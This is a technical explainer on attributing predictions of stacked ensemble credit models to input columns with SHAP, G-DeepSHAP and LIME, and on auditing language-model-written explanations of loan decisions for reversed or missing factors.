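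The software announcement *h2o release 3 44* says that, for credit denials, US regulatory commentary suggests comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the minimum for approval. If those people have an average predicted risk of 18%, the attributions for an applicant at 30% add up to 12 percentage points, instead of the 20 that separate the applicant from a typical person. A debt that is high for the general population but normal among people who barely qualified would then no longer appear in the explanation.

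The rows that mix two people's values can be unrealistic. If the applicant is 22 and the baseline applicant has worked for 30 years, the calculation will run the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. An alternative version of the Shapley value avoids such rows by averaging only over people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already switched. But it can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, if that input is correlated with one the model does use. Chen and colleagues prefer the version in the formula, partly for this reason.

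An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes should make the same choice, which may not be the default in H2O. H2O's guide *Model Explainability* warns that when inputs are correlated, its method for tree models can increase the contribution of an input that had no influence on the prediction. If users supply their own baseline data, H2O computes contributions against those rows instead, according to the reference page *Predict feature contributions*.

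### Averaging the members of a weighted ensemble

Shapley values are linear, so a weighted ensemble is easy to explain. If its output is $f = \sum_k w_k f_k$, then:

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_i(f_k)$$

The ensemble selected earlier from three base models gave the boosted trees a weight of 2/3, the neural network 1/3 and the random forest 0. With invented attributions for one applicant, in percentage points, the calculation is:

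| | Boosted trees (weight 2/3) | Neural network (weight 1/3) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the baseline data | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Debt | +12 | +21 | +15 |
| Short employment | +9 | +3 | +7 |
| Income | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Applicant's risk | 28 | 34 | 30 |

This adds no approximation beyond any in the members' own attributions. The same rule covers a base model made up of eight copies, one for each fold, because its output is a plain average of theirs. It also covers a stack whose meta-model is linear, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee point out in an earlier version of their paper, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021). In a layered AutoGluon model, however, the members of the final average are themselves stacked, so the lender can average their attributions only after tracing each one back to the original columns.

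All members must use the same baseline rows. If the boosted trees' attributions compare the applicant with all past borrowers and the neural network's compare the applicant with people who barely qualified, their average has no clear meaning.

The attributions must also be on the scale that the ensemble averages. Many tools explain a classifier's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. For tree-based classifiers, H2O's contributions add up to the raw prediction before the software converts it to a probability. Suppose two members with equal weights predict risks of 10% and 50%, and the ensemble averages these probabilities to predict 30%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives a prediction of 25%, so averaging log-odds attributions would explain a slightly different model. H2O can rescale contributions so that they add up to the probability, but *Predict feature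 contributions* warns that the results are only approximate SHAP values.

### Sampling the pipeline as a whole

When the meta-model is not linear, the lender can ignore the stack's internal structure and treat the pipeline as one function from applicant to risk. This only requires feeding in rows and reading the outputs, so it works equally well for a stack from AutoGluon, a pipeline that an agent wrote, or a model that the auditor may query but not open.

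The exact calculation takes too much computation for most tables. With 20 input columns, there are about a million sets of inputs to switch for every pair of applicant and baseline row, so software uses a sample of them. Permutation methods draw random orders, switch the inputs one at a time, and average the changes in the prediction for each input. KernelSHAP draws random sets of inputs and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from which inputs were switched. The weights ensure that the regression's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

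Suppose the lender explains 100 applicants against 100 baseline rows, using 2,000 sets of inputs for each applicant. That takes 100 × 100 × 2,000 = 20 million predictions. In the census run described earlier, every prediction depended on about 60 fitted models, so the same job there would take about 1.2 billion model evaluations. If the stack takes a millisecond per prediction, the job takes about five and a half hours. With 1,000 baseline rows, it would take ten times as long.

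Explaining one applicant takes 200,000 predictions, or a little over three minutes at the same speed. Computing time is therefore a reason to avoid sampling when explaining a whole portfolio, but not when responding to a complaint from one rejected applicant.

Sampling also adds noise. Halving the random error takes about four times as many predictions, and two inputs with similar attributions can swap ranks when the lender repeats the calculation. Fixing the random seed makes the attributions repeatable but no more accurate, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with several seeds and compare the results.

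If a model has no interactions among three or more inputs, each input's exact Shapley value is the average of two changes in the prediction, according to release notes on R-universe, a repository of packages for the statistical language R. The first is the change when that input switches first, with all the others at their baseline values, and the second is the change when it switches last. With 20 columns, this method takes about 41 predictions per baseline row instead of 2,000.

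A stack of boosted trees will usually have more complicated interactions, but the lender can check for them by comparing the sum of the credits with the change in the prediction. For example, if the prediction is the product of three yes/no inputs, the shortcut gives each a credit of 0.5, which adds up to 1.5 although the prediction rises by only 1. A mismatch proves that the shortcut has failed, while a match is weaker evidence that it worked, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

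### Passing attributions back through the stack

Chen and colleagues developed a faster method for stacks, G-DeepSHAP, which explains one layer at a time. It first computes attributions for the meta-model as if the base models' outputs were ordinary inputs. Then it divides each base model's share among that model's own inputs, in proportion to their attributions within the base model. For a stack with base models $g_k$, the attribution of input $i$ relative to one baseline row is:

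$$\phi_i = \psi_i + \sum_k \psi_{g_k}\,\frac{\phi_i(g_k, x, b)}{g_k(x) - g_k(b)}$$

Here $\psi_{g_k}$ is the meta-model's attribution to the output of base model $k$, and $\psi_i$ is its attribution to input $i$, if the meta-model receives that input directly. If a base model's output is the same for the applicant and the baseline row, its term counts as zero. The software repeats the calculation for every baseline row and averages the results.

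Suppose a meta-model predicts an applicant's risk from the applicant's income and the outputs of two base models, boosted trees and a neural network. Its prediction is 20 points higher for this applicant than for the baseline. The boosted trees' prediction is 16 points higher, with 12 points from debt and 4 from income. The neural network's prediction is 20 points higher, with 10 points each from debt and income.

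| Input to the meta-model | Meta-model's attribution | Passed to debt | Passed to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees' output | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Neural network's output | +10 | +5 | +5 |
| Income itself | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | +20 | +14 | +6 |

Debt accounts for three-quarters of the rise in the boosted trees' prediction, so it receives 9 of their 12 points. Income affects the output by three routes, and the method adds up its contributions along them. The method is fast because there are quick ways to explain each kind of model in the stack, including exact ones for trees and linear models. Chen and colleagues prove that the attributions always sum to the correct total, and that each attribution is exact if every model in the stack is linear.

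In other cases the division is only approximate, and a small example shows the error. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be yes/no inputs, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Base model A outputs $x_1 x_2$, base model B outputs $x_2$, and the meta-model multiplies the two outputs, so the stack outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with the values (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), neither input has any effect without the other, so their exact Shapley values are both 0.5.

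G-DeepSHAP gives half the credit to A and half to B. A's half splits equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, while B's half goes entirely to $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets 0.25 and $x_2$ gets 0.75. Both answers add up to 1, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. If the search had kept only model A, the predictions would not change, but G-DeepSHAP would give 0.5 to each input. An applicant could be given a different main reason for rejection because the software trained one more model before its time ran out.

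Errors can be larger when the meta-model consists of trees, because their output changes in steps. Suppose the meta-model adds 4 points of risk when the neural network's prediction passes 20%. The network predicts 19.9% for the baseline row and 20.1% for the applicant, whose debt adds 6 points and whose income subtracts 5.8. The exact Shapley values are 4 points for debt and 0 for income, since adding debt moves the prediction above 20% whether it is added before or after income, and adding income never moves it across 20%. The layered rule multiplies the network's attributions by 4/0.2 = 20, giving +120 points for debt and −116 for income.

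Averaging over many baseline rows dilutes such values, but a few can still dominate the result. No exact attribution for a probability can exceed 100 percentage points, so an auditor who finds a larger one for any baseline row knows that the method has failed for that row. An earlier workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019), also tested a more elaborate rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. That rule would give the right answer here. On a toy function, its results were closer to the exact values than the simple rule's, but G-DeepSHAP uses the simple rule.

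### What the credit-data experiment found

Chen and colleagues tested G-DeepSHAP on a dataset of home equity credit line applications that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explainable models. They built a stack of three models from 22 input columns. A set of boosted trees used three columns to produce a "fraud score", and a neural network used nine others to produce a "credit score". The bank's own model, another set of boosted trees, used both scores and the remaining ten columns to predict whether the applicant would repay, with an AUC of 0.681.

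The evaluation used four methods to explain the predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baseline rows. To compare the methods, it measured how far each applicant's prediction fell when the five inputs that had the largest positive attributions were replaced. The test was repeated for the five inputs that had the most negative attributions. A good method should find the inputs whose replacement changes the prediction most.

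On this test, G-DeepSHAP performed about as well as the best sampling methods, KernelSHAP and IME (a permutation method), and was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, and was about ten times as fast.

The layered method also produced a more useful explanation than analyzing the bank's model alone, which attributed the prediction mostly to the fraud and credit scores. Passing those attributions back through the models that produced the scores showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

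The experiment is good evidence that the method usually finds the most influential inputs, but weaker evidence that it assigns them the right amounts. Replacing two inputs changes the prediction by the same amount whether the method gives them 0.5 each or 0.25 and 0.75. The two base models also had no columns in common, whereas AutoML software normally gives every base model all the columns.

Another experiment in the 2021 version used five neural networks that shared their inputs, but Chen and colleagues report only that most of the attributions looked similarly reasonable. The 2019 paper included a numerical test on simulated data, in which a neural network fed a set of boosted trees. The layered method did slightly better than KernelSHAP and IME, perhaps because those two methods' estimates were noisy. But the outcome in that data was essentially a sum of 20 columns, so the experiment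 barely tested interactions, where the layered rule goes wrong.

Chen and colleagues suggest using G-DeepSHAP to debug models or find results that deserve a closer look. For high-stakes decisions, they write, it may be better to run a method with stronger guarantees to completion or to use an interpretable model. Rejecting a loan application is such a decision, so the lender could use the layered method to scan all its applicants, then sample the whole pipeline for any applicant who asks for an explanation.

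Sampling the whole pipeline may be impossible when another company owns part of the stack. A lender that buys its credit score from a bureau, for example, can't do it without access to the bureau's model. With G-DeepSHAP, the lender can send the bureau the attribution for the score, and the bureau can divide it among the original inputs without revealing the model. Both companies have to cooperate and use the same baseline applicants. Chen and colleagues call the method a promising direction for such cases, where the safer alternatives aren't feasible.

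The layered method can also explain a model's errors if the user adds the loss as a final layer. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then changed people's weights from kilograms to pounds in two later rounds. Attributions for the predictions looked much the same, so the fault was easy to overlook. Attributions for the loss showed that weight was causing many of the errors among people who died. They did not clearly show the fault among survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective. A lender could use the same method to detect a switch from annual to monthly income figures.

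H2O added G-DeepSHAP for its stacked ensembles in version 3.44 (2023). The user has to supply baseline data, and every model in the stack must be a neural network, a random forest, one of two kinds of boosted trees, or a generalized linear model. Memory can be a problem because the method compares every applicant with every baseline row. For 1,000 applicants, 100 baseline rows and 20 base models, the formula in *h2o release 3 44* gives an upper limit of 2.1 million rows of intermediate results.

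### Attributions that explain something else

Some charts used to explain an ensemble show how much each base model contributed to the output, but not how much each input did. They can help an auditor see how the ensemble combines its models. In the five-network experiment, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of combining the networks. A logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. A set of boosted trees did best overall, but unexpectedly, a high prediction from one of those two networks lowered its final prediction. A rejected applicant, however, can't learn from such a chart which details of their application counted against them.

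A second kind averages the members' attributions but uses the wrong weights. The R package *shapley*, available on CRAN, weights each model's SHAP values by the model's performance, whether the models come from a tuning search or a stacked ensemble. Haghish, in *Package {shapley}*, also describes applying the calculation to an AutoML leaderboard. In a stacked ensemble, a meta-model learns how to combine the base models' predictions, so a base model's accuracy alone does not determine its influence. The package documentation instead justifies the weighting by stating that stacked ensembles weight their base models by performance.

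Suppose the boosted trees, random forest and neural network in the earlier weighted ensemble have accuracies of 88%, 87% and 86%, and their attributions to debt are 12, 6 and 21 points. Averaging these attributions by accuracy gives debt 13 points. The correct figure is 15, which comes from using the ensemble's own weights, including a weight of zero for the forest. In the example with five neural networks, one network's high predictions lowered the final risk, so giving it a positive weight would reverse the sign of its contribution.

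The package is better suited to its other purpose, finding inputs that matter across many good models instead of in one "best" model. Even then, the results only show which inputs the models use, and these may include inputs they should not use. In the documentation's example, 50 boosted-tree models predict an outcome for prostate cancer patients. A column named ID, presumably a patient number, gets 14% of the total importance and ranks fourth of the eight inputs, almost level with a standard blood test for the disease. An auditor should treat a result like that as a sign of leakage or overfitting, even if it is stable across models.

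The third kind of chart explains a different model. H2O has a function that produces a set of charts for a finished AutoML search. According to *Model Explainability*, it can't compute variable importance for a stacked ensemble, so if an ensemble leads the leaderboard, the variable importance chart shows the best model that isn't stacked. The SHAP charts, including the one for an individual applicant, show the best tree-based model. The confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong predictions, describes the leading ensemble, so a single report can show the ensemble's errors alongside explanations of another model's predictions.

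The substitute might be useful for explaining the ensemble if their predictions are close, but it isn't necessarily one of the ensemble's most influential members. For an applicant near the cutoff, the substitute's output might be approval while the ensemble's is rejection. The chart would then explain an approval even though the lender rejected the applicant.

Since version 3.44, users have been able to supply baseline data to the same function. *Generate Model Explanations* notes that this makes SHAP values available for more models but can take more time and memory. The guide still lists the variable importance chart as unavailable for stacked ensembles. An auditor should check that the model named on each chart is the one in use, and ask the lender to compute contributions directly from the ensemble.

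### Tracing constructed features to the original columns

Even attributions for the right model can be hard to use if its inputs aren't the fields the applicant filled in. Data preparation may turn occupation into a dozen yes/no columns and replace a missing income with the median. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that models are only as interpretable as their features, and that even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features are obscure.

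*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an open-source framework, converts explanations back into terms that users understand by undoing the data preparation steps one at a time. If a step split occupation into yes/no columns, Pyreal adds up the columns' attributions. Rescaling an income doesn't change its attribution, so the software only has to restore the original value for display. The conversion stops when it reaches a step it cannot undo. Zytek and colleagues ran a user study with 94 people, but they did not evaluate how faithful the converted explanations are to the model, which they left to future work.

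Adding up the attributions of the occupation columns preserves the total, but the sum may differ from the attribution occupation would get as a single input. If the applicant is a nurse and the baseline applicant a farmer, switching the yes/no columns one by one produces rows for people who have both occupations or neither. The training data contains no such people, yet the model's predictions for them affect the attributions. If the applicant left the income field empty, the attribution to "income" describes the median that the software inserted, and the explanation should include that fact.

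Many tools can handle only transformation steps that each start from a single column. Interpret-Community's *Raw feature transformations* gives this as the general condition for explaining predictions in terms of raw features. Automated feature construction often combines several columns instead. *Driverless AI Transformations*, the documentation of a commercial AutoML product from H2O's developers, describes a feature that groups people by bill amount, education, marital status and sex, then replaces each group with an estimate of how often the outcome occurs in it. Dividing this feature's attribution equally among the four columns would assign a quarter of it to sex, regardless of how much effect sex had.

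The lender can divide such an attribution more sensibly by treating the construction step as another layer. Suppose an agent added a debt-to-income ratio, and its attribution is 12 points of risk. The applicant owes $20,000 on an income of $40,000, a ratio of 0.5, and the baseline applicant owes $10,000 on $50,000, a ratio of 0.2. Changing debt from the baseline value to the applicant's raises the ratio by 0.2 if debt is changed before income, and by 0.25 if it is changed after. The average is 0.225, which leaves 0.075 of the 0.3 difference for income, so debt gets 9 of the 12 points and income gets 3. This method uses the same rule as G-DeepSHAP and can fail in the same ways.

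Another approach recovers the original values from the model's inputs, but this requires every step to be reversible. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (2025) calls methods with this requirement impractical. For example, nobody can work out an applicant's education and sex from their group's default rate.

Sampling the whole pipeline avoids the problem if the function being explained includes all the preparation steps. The software switches occupation as a unit, recomputes every constructed feature and passes the result through the stack. In the example with four columns, the attribution for sex would include its effect through the group rate and any other route. This works only for steps inside the pipeline. If a script computed the debt-to-income ratio before the search and the lender didn't keep the original debts, the software can attribute the prediction to the ratio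 but not to the debts.

An original column can also mislead. In the credit-line experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a low number of months since the last missed payment was a sign of good risk, even though a low number would normally mean a recent missed payment. This is probably because the dataset uses negative codes for special cases, including −7 for people with no missed payments on record. The attribution may well be correct, but someone who didn't know the codes would give applicants the opposite of the real reason.

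## Checking the attributions and the sentences written from them

Applicants and loan officers rarely see attributions as numbers. More often they read a few sentences based on them, which a language model may have written. These sentences can misdescribe the attributions, which can themselves misdescribe the model. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system that explains its predictions this way, then checked both the attributions and the sentences.

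### The stack and what it gained

Pratama and Tseng used a public table of 32,581 loan applications with a default rate of 22%. Their base models were four boosted-tree models and a neural network, and a small neural meta-model combined their out-of-fold predictions. On 6,517 test applications, the stack had an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.940 for the best single model, a random forest. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016 on a cautious test).

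The stack's practical gain over the random forest was small. With each model at its own cutoff, the stack missed 364 of the 1,422 defaults and rejected 40 good applicants, while the random forest missed 370 and rejected 44. If a missed default costs ten times as much as a wrongly rejected applicant, the stack lowers the total cost by 1.7%.

People, not AutoML software, designed this stack, and they gave its boosted trees different depths so that the trees would make different mistakes. Most of their checks need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on an automated stack. Automation makes checking harder, though, because a search may return dozens of base models, many of them near copies of one another, and may add constructed features that don't correspond to anything on the application form.

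### Comparing the base models

Pratama and Tseng computed SHAP values for each base model and compared the ten most important of the 17 input columns. Two base models shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten. Two random lists of ten would share 5.9 on average, so the agreement is real but weaker than an 86% overlap suggests. The models also ranked the columns similarly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.78, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Loan grade and the loan's size relative to income were in every model's top three.

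The main drivers therefore don't depend on one choice of algorithm. But four of the five models were boosted trees, and all five used the same columns. If one column had leaked the outcome, every model would probably have ranked it highly, and their rankings would have been even more alike.

An auditor can make similar comparisons for automated ensembles with cattleia, an open-source web application that Kozak, Kędzierski and colleagues (2024) present in *Deciphering AutoML Ensembles*. It loads a finished ensemble from auto-sklearn, AutoGluon or FLAML without retraining it. For each pair of classifiers, it computes how often they predict the same class and how accurate they would be together. It also shows permutation importance, which is how much shuffling a column lowers each model's score. An auditor might find that one model relies on postcode while the others ignore it.

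Users can also change the ensemble's weights with sliders and see how the scores change. In one example, cutting an ensemble from 11 models to six improved every displayed metric. Kozak and colleagues call such cases rare and advise checking the new ensemble on test data.

### Comparing SHAP with LIME

Agreement between models doesn't show that the attribution method is sound, so Pratama and Tseng also compared SHAP with LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain one prediction with a surrogate model that only has to be accurate nearby. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant and runs the full model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions:

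$$g^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the full model and $g$ is a candidate surrogate. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$, and the weights $\pi_x$ are larger for copies more similar to the applicant. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs the surrogate uses. The coefficients of the selected surrogate are the explanation.

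SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important columns. Two random lists of ten from the 17 columns would share eight or more about 5% of the time. The two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared columns in the same order, a rank correlation of 0.43, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Their top three columns had only one in common. LIME's top column, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Some of the difference may come from the samples, because the SHAP ranking used 100 applicants and the LIME ranking used 50.

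Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define several measures for such comparisons. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement only if it has the same direction. Suppose one method lists debt (+), employment (+) and income (−), and another lists debt (+), income (+) and employment (+). Their feature agreement is 1, their rank agreement 1/3 and their sign agreement 2/3.

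Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into disagreements between methods. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule to resolve disagreements, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to resolve them. Pratama and Tseng had planned to average the SHAP and LIME scores, but concluded that this produces a third ranking that isn't a consensus of the other two, and that it would be better to use the features that both methods agree on.

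When LIME and SHAP disagree, it is often because they measure different things. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.1 percentage points, and an applicant earns $40,000. LIME gives income a negative coefficient, because more income would lower the risk. If the baseline income is $60,000, SHAP gives income a value of +2 percentage points, because the applicant earns $20,000 less than the baseline, which raises the risk. Both results are correct, even though their signs are opposite. Some LIME tools sort incomes into ranges first, which makes the signs easier to compare.

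Something similar may explain the result for home ownership. If few applicants own their homes outright, changing that column could have a large effect on a prediction, which LIME would detect. The average SHAP value would still be small, because most applicants have the same home ownership status as the baseline.

A poor surrogate is a more serious reason for disagreement. To test a surrogate's fidelity, an auditor can create new copies of the applicant and compare the surrogate's predictions for them with the full model's. If the surrogate accounts for only 30% of the variation in the model's predictions, its coefficients are a poor guide to the model. For a surrogate of the whole model, such as a small decision tree, the auditor should measure fidelity separately for rejected applicants. If the model rejects 200 of 2,000 people, a tree that approves everyone matches 90% of the model's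 decisions but explains none of the rejections.

### Whether income raises or lowers the risk

A sentence about a loan decision usually gives a direction, such as "your income increased your risk". Pratama and Tseng checked how consistent these directions were by counting how often each column's SHAP value had its more common sign. This was 79% of the time for the loan's size relative to income and 76% for loan grade, but only 53% for income, which is close to an even split. They explain some of this inconsistency by interactions, since income can raise the risk when the loan is large and lower it otherwise.

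However, the 53% doesn't show that the model treats income inconsistently. If more income always lowers the risk, applicants who earn more than the baseline get a negative attribution and those who earn less get a positive one. The figure would then be 50% if half the applicants were on each side.

A better check is to plot each applicant's attribution against their income. If the points lie close to one downward-sloping line, the effect is consistent. If applicants with the same income have attributions with opposite signs, the cause is an interaction or noise. The auditor can tell which by repeating the calculation for the same applicant with new random seeds and new samples of baseline rows. If the sign changes, the lender shouldn't state a direction.

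Pratama and Tseng also tested how much predictions changed when they altered the inputs slightly, with a perturbation strength of 1%. The average change was 7.8 percentage points, above their limit of 5, and the largest was 33. Predictions were most sensitive to income. Two nearly identical applicants could therefore get quite different predictions, and different explanations too.

### Why a prior default ranked sixteenth

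In a logistic regression on the same data, a prior default and the interest rate were among the strongest predictors. In the stack, a prior default ranked 16th of the 17 columns and the interest rate 12th. Pratama and Tseng's explanation is that the loan grade, a rating from A to G, already reflects both. If an old default lowered an applicant's grade, the attributions will be large for the grade and small for the default. They describe the model accurately but are misleading about the decision, which matters if the lender is legally required to give reasons for it.

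Kozak and colleagues overlook this problem in one example. They assume that an ensemble trained on bank marketing data is fair because job, marital status and education had little importance in it. But other columns could contain the same information, just as loan grade can contain information about a prior default.

An ablation test, which removes part of the input and measures what changes, could check the explanation about loan grade. With invented AUCs, the results might be:

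| Columns removed before retraining | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Prior default | 0.95 |
| Loan grade | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Removing the prior default column has little or no effect on the AUC while the grade column is present, but lowers it by 0.03 once the grade is removed, so the two columns overlap.

Ablation can also test a whole ranking. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), described by Krishna and colleagues, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and retrains the model. If the score falls no more than it does after removing random features, either the ranking is wrong or the remaining features contain the same information.

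Retraining without a column produces a new model, which may use the remaining columns differently. To test the model in use, the auditor can instead replace the column's values and rerun that model, although this may create unrealistic applicants. Retraining is better for finding out whether other columns contain the same information.

### Telling a fault from a real interaction

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreements between attribution methods to differences in how they treat interactions and correlated inputs. In their example, a prediction includes the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A method that averages over $x_2$ gives $x_1$ an effect of zero, because the positive and negative cases cancel. A method that keeps $x_2$ at its actual value gives $3x_1x_2$. If the data is split by $x_2$, both methods give $3x_1$ where $x_2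 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$.

GRANITE splits the data repeatedly, as a decision tree does, to search for groups in which attribution methods agree. If two methods disagree about income overall but agree among large loans and among small loans, income and loan size probably interact in the model. The lender should then describe both inputs together, for example by telling the applicant that their income is low for a loan of this size.

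If the disagreement remains in every group, the auditor should look for other causes. The theory behind GRANITE concerns how methods are defined, so it doesn't cover sampling noise or programming errors. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME, also lists sparse data and locally unstable models as possible causes.

| What the auditor finds | Possible harmless reason | Sign of a fault |
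|---|---|---|
| Two methods give opposite directions | One measures a slope and the other a difference from the baseline | The directions still differ when both methods answer the same question within a narrow group |
| An input's direction varies between applicants | Their values are on different sides of the baseline, or the input interacts with another | The direction changes for one applicant when only the random seed changes |
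| Base models rank the inputs differently | The ensemble combines different kinds of model | One member relies heavily on a column such as a customer number |
| An apparently important input gets little credit | Another column carries the same information | The preparation code has blanked or dropped the column |
| SHAP values don't add up to the difference from the baseline | Rounding | The software explained another model or used the wrong scale |

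### A summary that reversed three factors

For the final step, Pratama and Tseng used phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2023. Its prompt contained the predicted risk, the applicant's details, and the four inputs with the largest attributions, including whether each raised or lowered the predicted risk. It also listed the inputs that mattered most across all applicants.

The summary examined was for a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The stack predicted a 94% risk of default. According to the summary, the risk was "high due to their age, income, and home ownership status", and the venture increased it further.

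| Factor | Attribution | Effect according to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks, and this summary fails all of them:

- **Membership:** every factor in the summary must be one of those supplied as drivers. Age was not among the four.
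- **Direction:** the stated effect of each factor must match the sign of its attribution. The summary reverses age, income and venture purpose.
- **Coverage:** the factor with the largest attribution must appear. The summary leaves out the loan amount, although the applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income.

If a summary fails a check, the recommended replacement is a fixed template, such as "The factor that most increased your risk was the loan amount."

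They also conclude that careful prompting isn't enough to prevent such errors, but the case is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. They describe a prompt with instructions to name at least three features and avoid numbers, but the template in their appendix contains neither. The template also doesn't restrict the model to the four drivers, and it includes the applicant's age among the other details. It does state the direction of each driver, though, so the reversals for income and venture purpose are clear errors.

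The direction check is reliable only if the attributions are correct. These came from averaging SHAP and LIME scores after rescaling them, normally to between 0 and 1. An average of scores in that range can't be negative, but some of the attributions are, and Pratama and Tseng don't explain why. A lender should instead check its summaries against SHAP values for the whole pipeline. It should also set a minimum attribution size for any factor that a summary may mention, because an attribution as small as −0.009 could have the wrong sign by chance.

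A summary can pass all three checks and still be wrong. This summary also described the applicant as similar to other high-risk cases, a claim none of the checks covers. The checks don't test the predicted risk either. The stack's average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual default rates, was 0.117, more than twice the limit Pratama and Tseng had set.

This single case shows that a language model can state the opposite of the evidence in its prompt, but not how often this happens.

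### How often language models make these mistakes

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured error rates for five language models. Each model explained 400 unfavorable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes or law school admission, using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each explanation so that software could compare them with the SHAP values.

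| Language model | Correct directions, all data | Correct directions, credit data | Top three inputs mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% | 99.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% | 97.0% |

These figures count individual inputs, and each explanation covers three. If the errors were independent, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would contain at least one reversed direction. Omitting the most important input, as phi-2 did, was much less common. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a lender that chooses a small model to save money may get results like those near the bottom of the table.

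In 86% of the reversals, the model presented a favorable factor as a reason for the refusal. For example, in the promotion data, one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

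In a third of the student cases, all three inputs in the prompt favored the student. Two of the models then invented weaknesses to justify the decision. A lender could reduce this problem by always supplying the factors that raised the risk, even if other factors had larger attributions.

Before software can check a summary, it has to turn the free text into a list of claims. This makes automatic checking harder than Pratama and Tseng imply when they write that their checks need no language model. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractions by hand and found errors in six.

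He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used similar checks to correct explanations. They started with 100 explanations by a DeepSeek model, of which 31 had an error in a factor's value, direction or rank. This probably overstates the usual rate, because they chose the worst of four sets. A language model extracted the claims, a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and the language model rewrote any explanation that failed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the extraction and rewriting, three explanations still failed after two rounds. That count excludes any errors the extraction missed. He and Martens did not look for such errors because earlier work had found none.

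Another version included an agent to make the text flow better, and 28 explanations still failed after two rounds. The agent sometimes suggested reordering factors or reversing an effect to match common sense. A lender that edits its summaries for style should therefore rerun the checks afterwards.

A second language model can also judge the whole explanation. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open models in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, mostly on explanations of a model's overall behavior. By their own review, between 22% and 41% of the explanations were faulty before checking.

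The best checker, Qwen3 30B, caught 182 of 209 faulty explanations according to the results table (the text gives 164) and wrongly rejected 18 of 731 sound ones. DeepSeek-R1 14B accepted nearly everything and caught only nine of the 209, so a lender using it would have seen few rejections and might have concluded that the explanations were good. Before relying on a checker, a lender should test it on summaries with planted errors, including reversed directions and missing factors.

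## Testing whether another run would give another explanation

Even if the explanation written for an applicant matches the attributions, and the attributions match the model, both may depend on which model the search returned. With a different random seed, the lender might get an equally accurate model that gives the same applicant different reasons. An auditor can check for this by running the search again with a different seed.

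### Many models within a tolerance

The Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that scores almost as well as the best. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that a search could return, $\mathcal{L}(m)$ the error of model $m$, $m^*$ the best model and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, the set is:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{m \in \mathcal{M} : \mathcal{L}(m) \le \mathcal{L}(m^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

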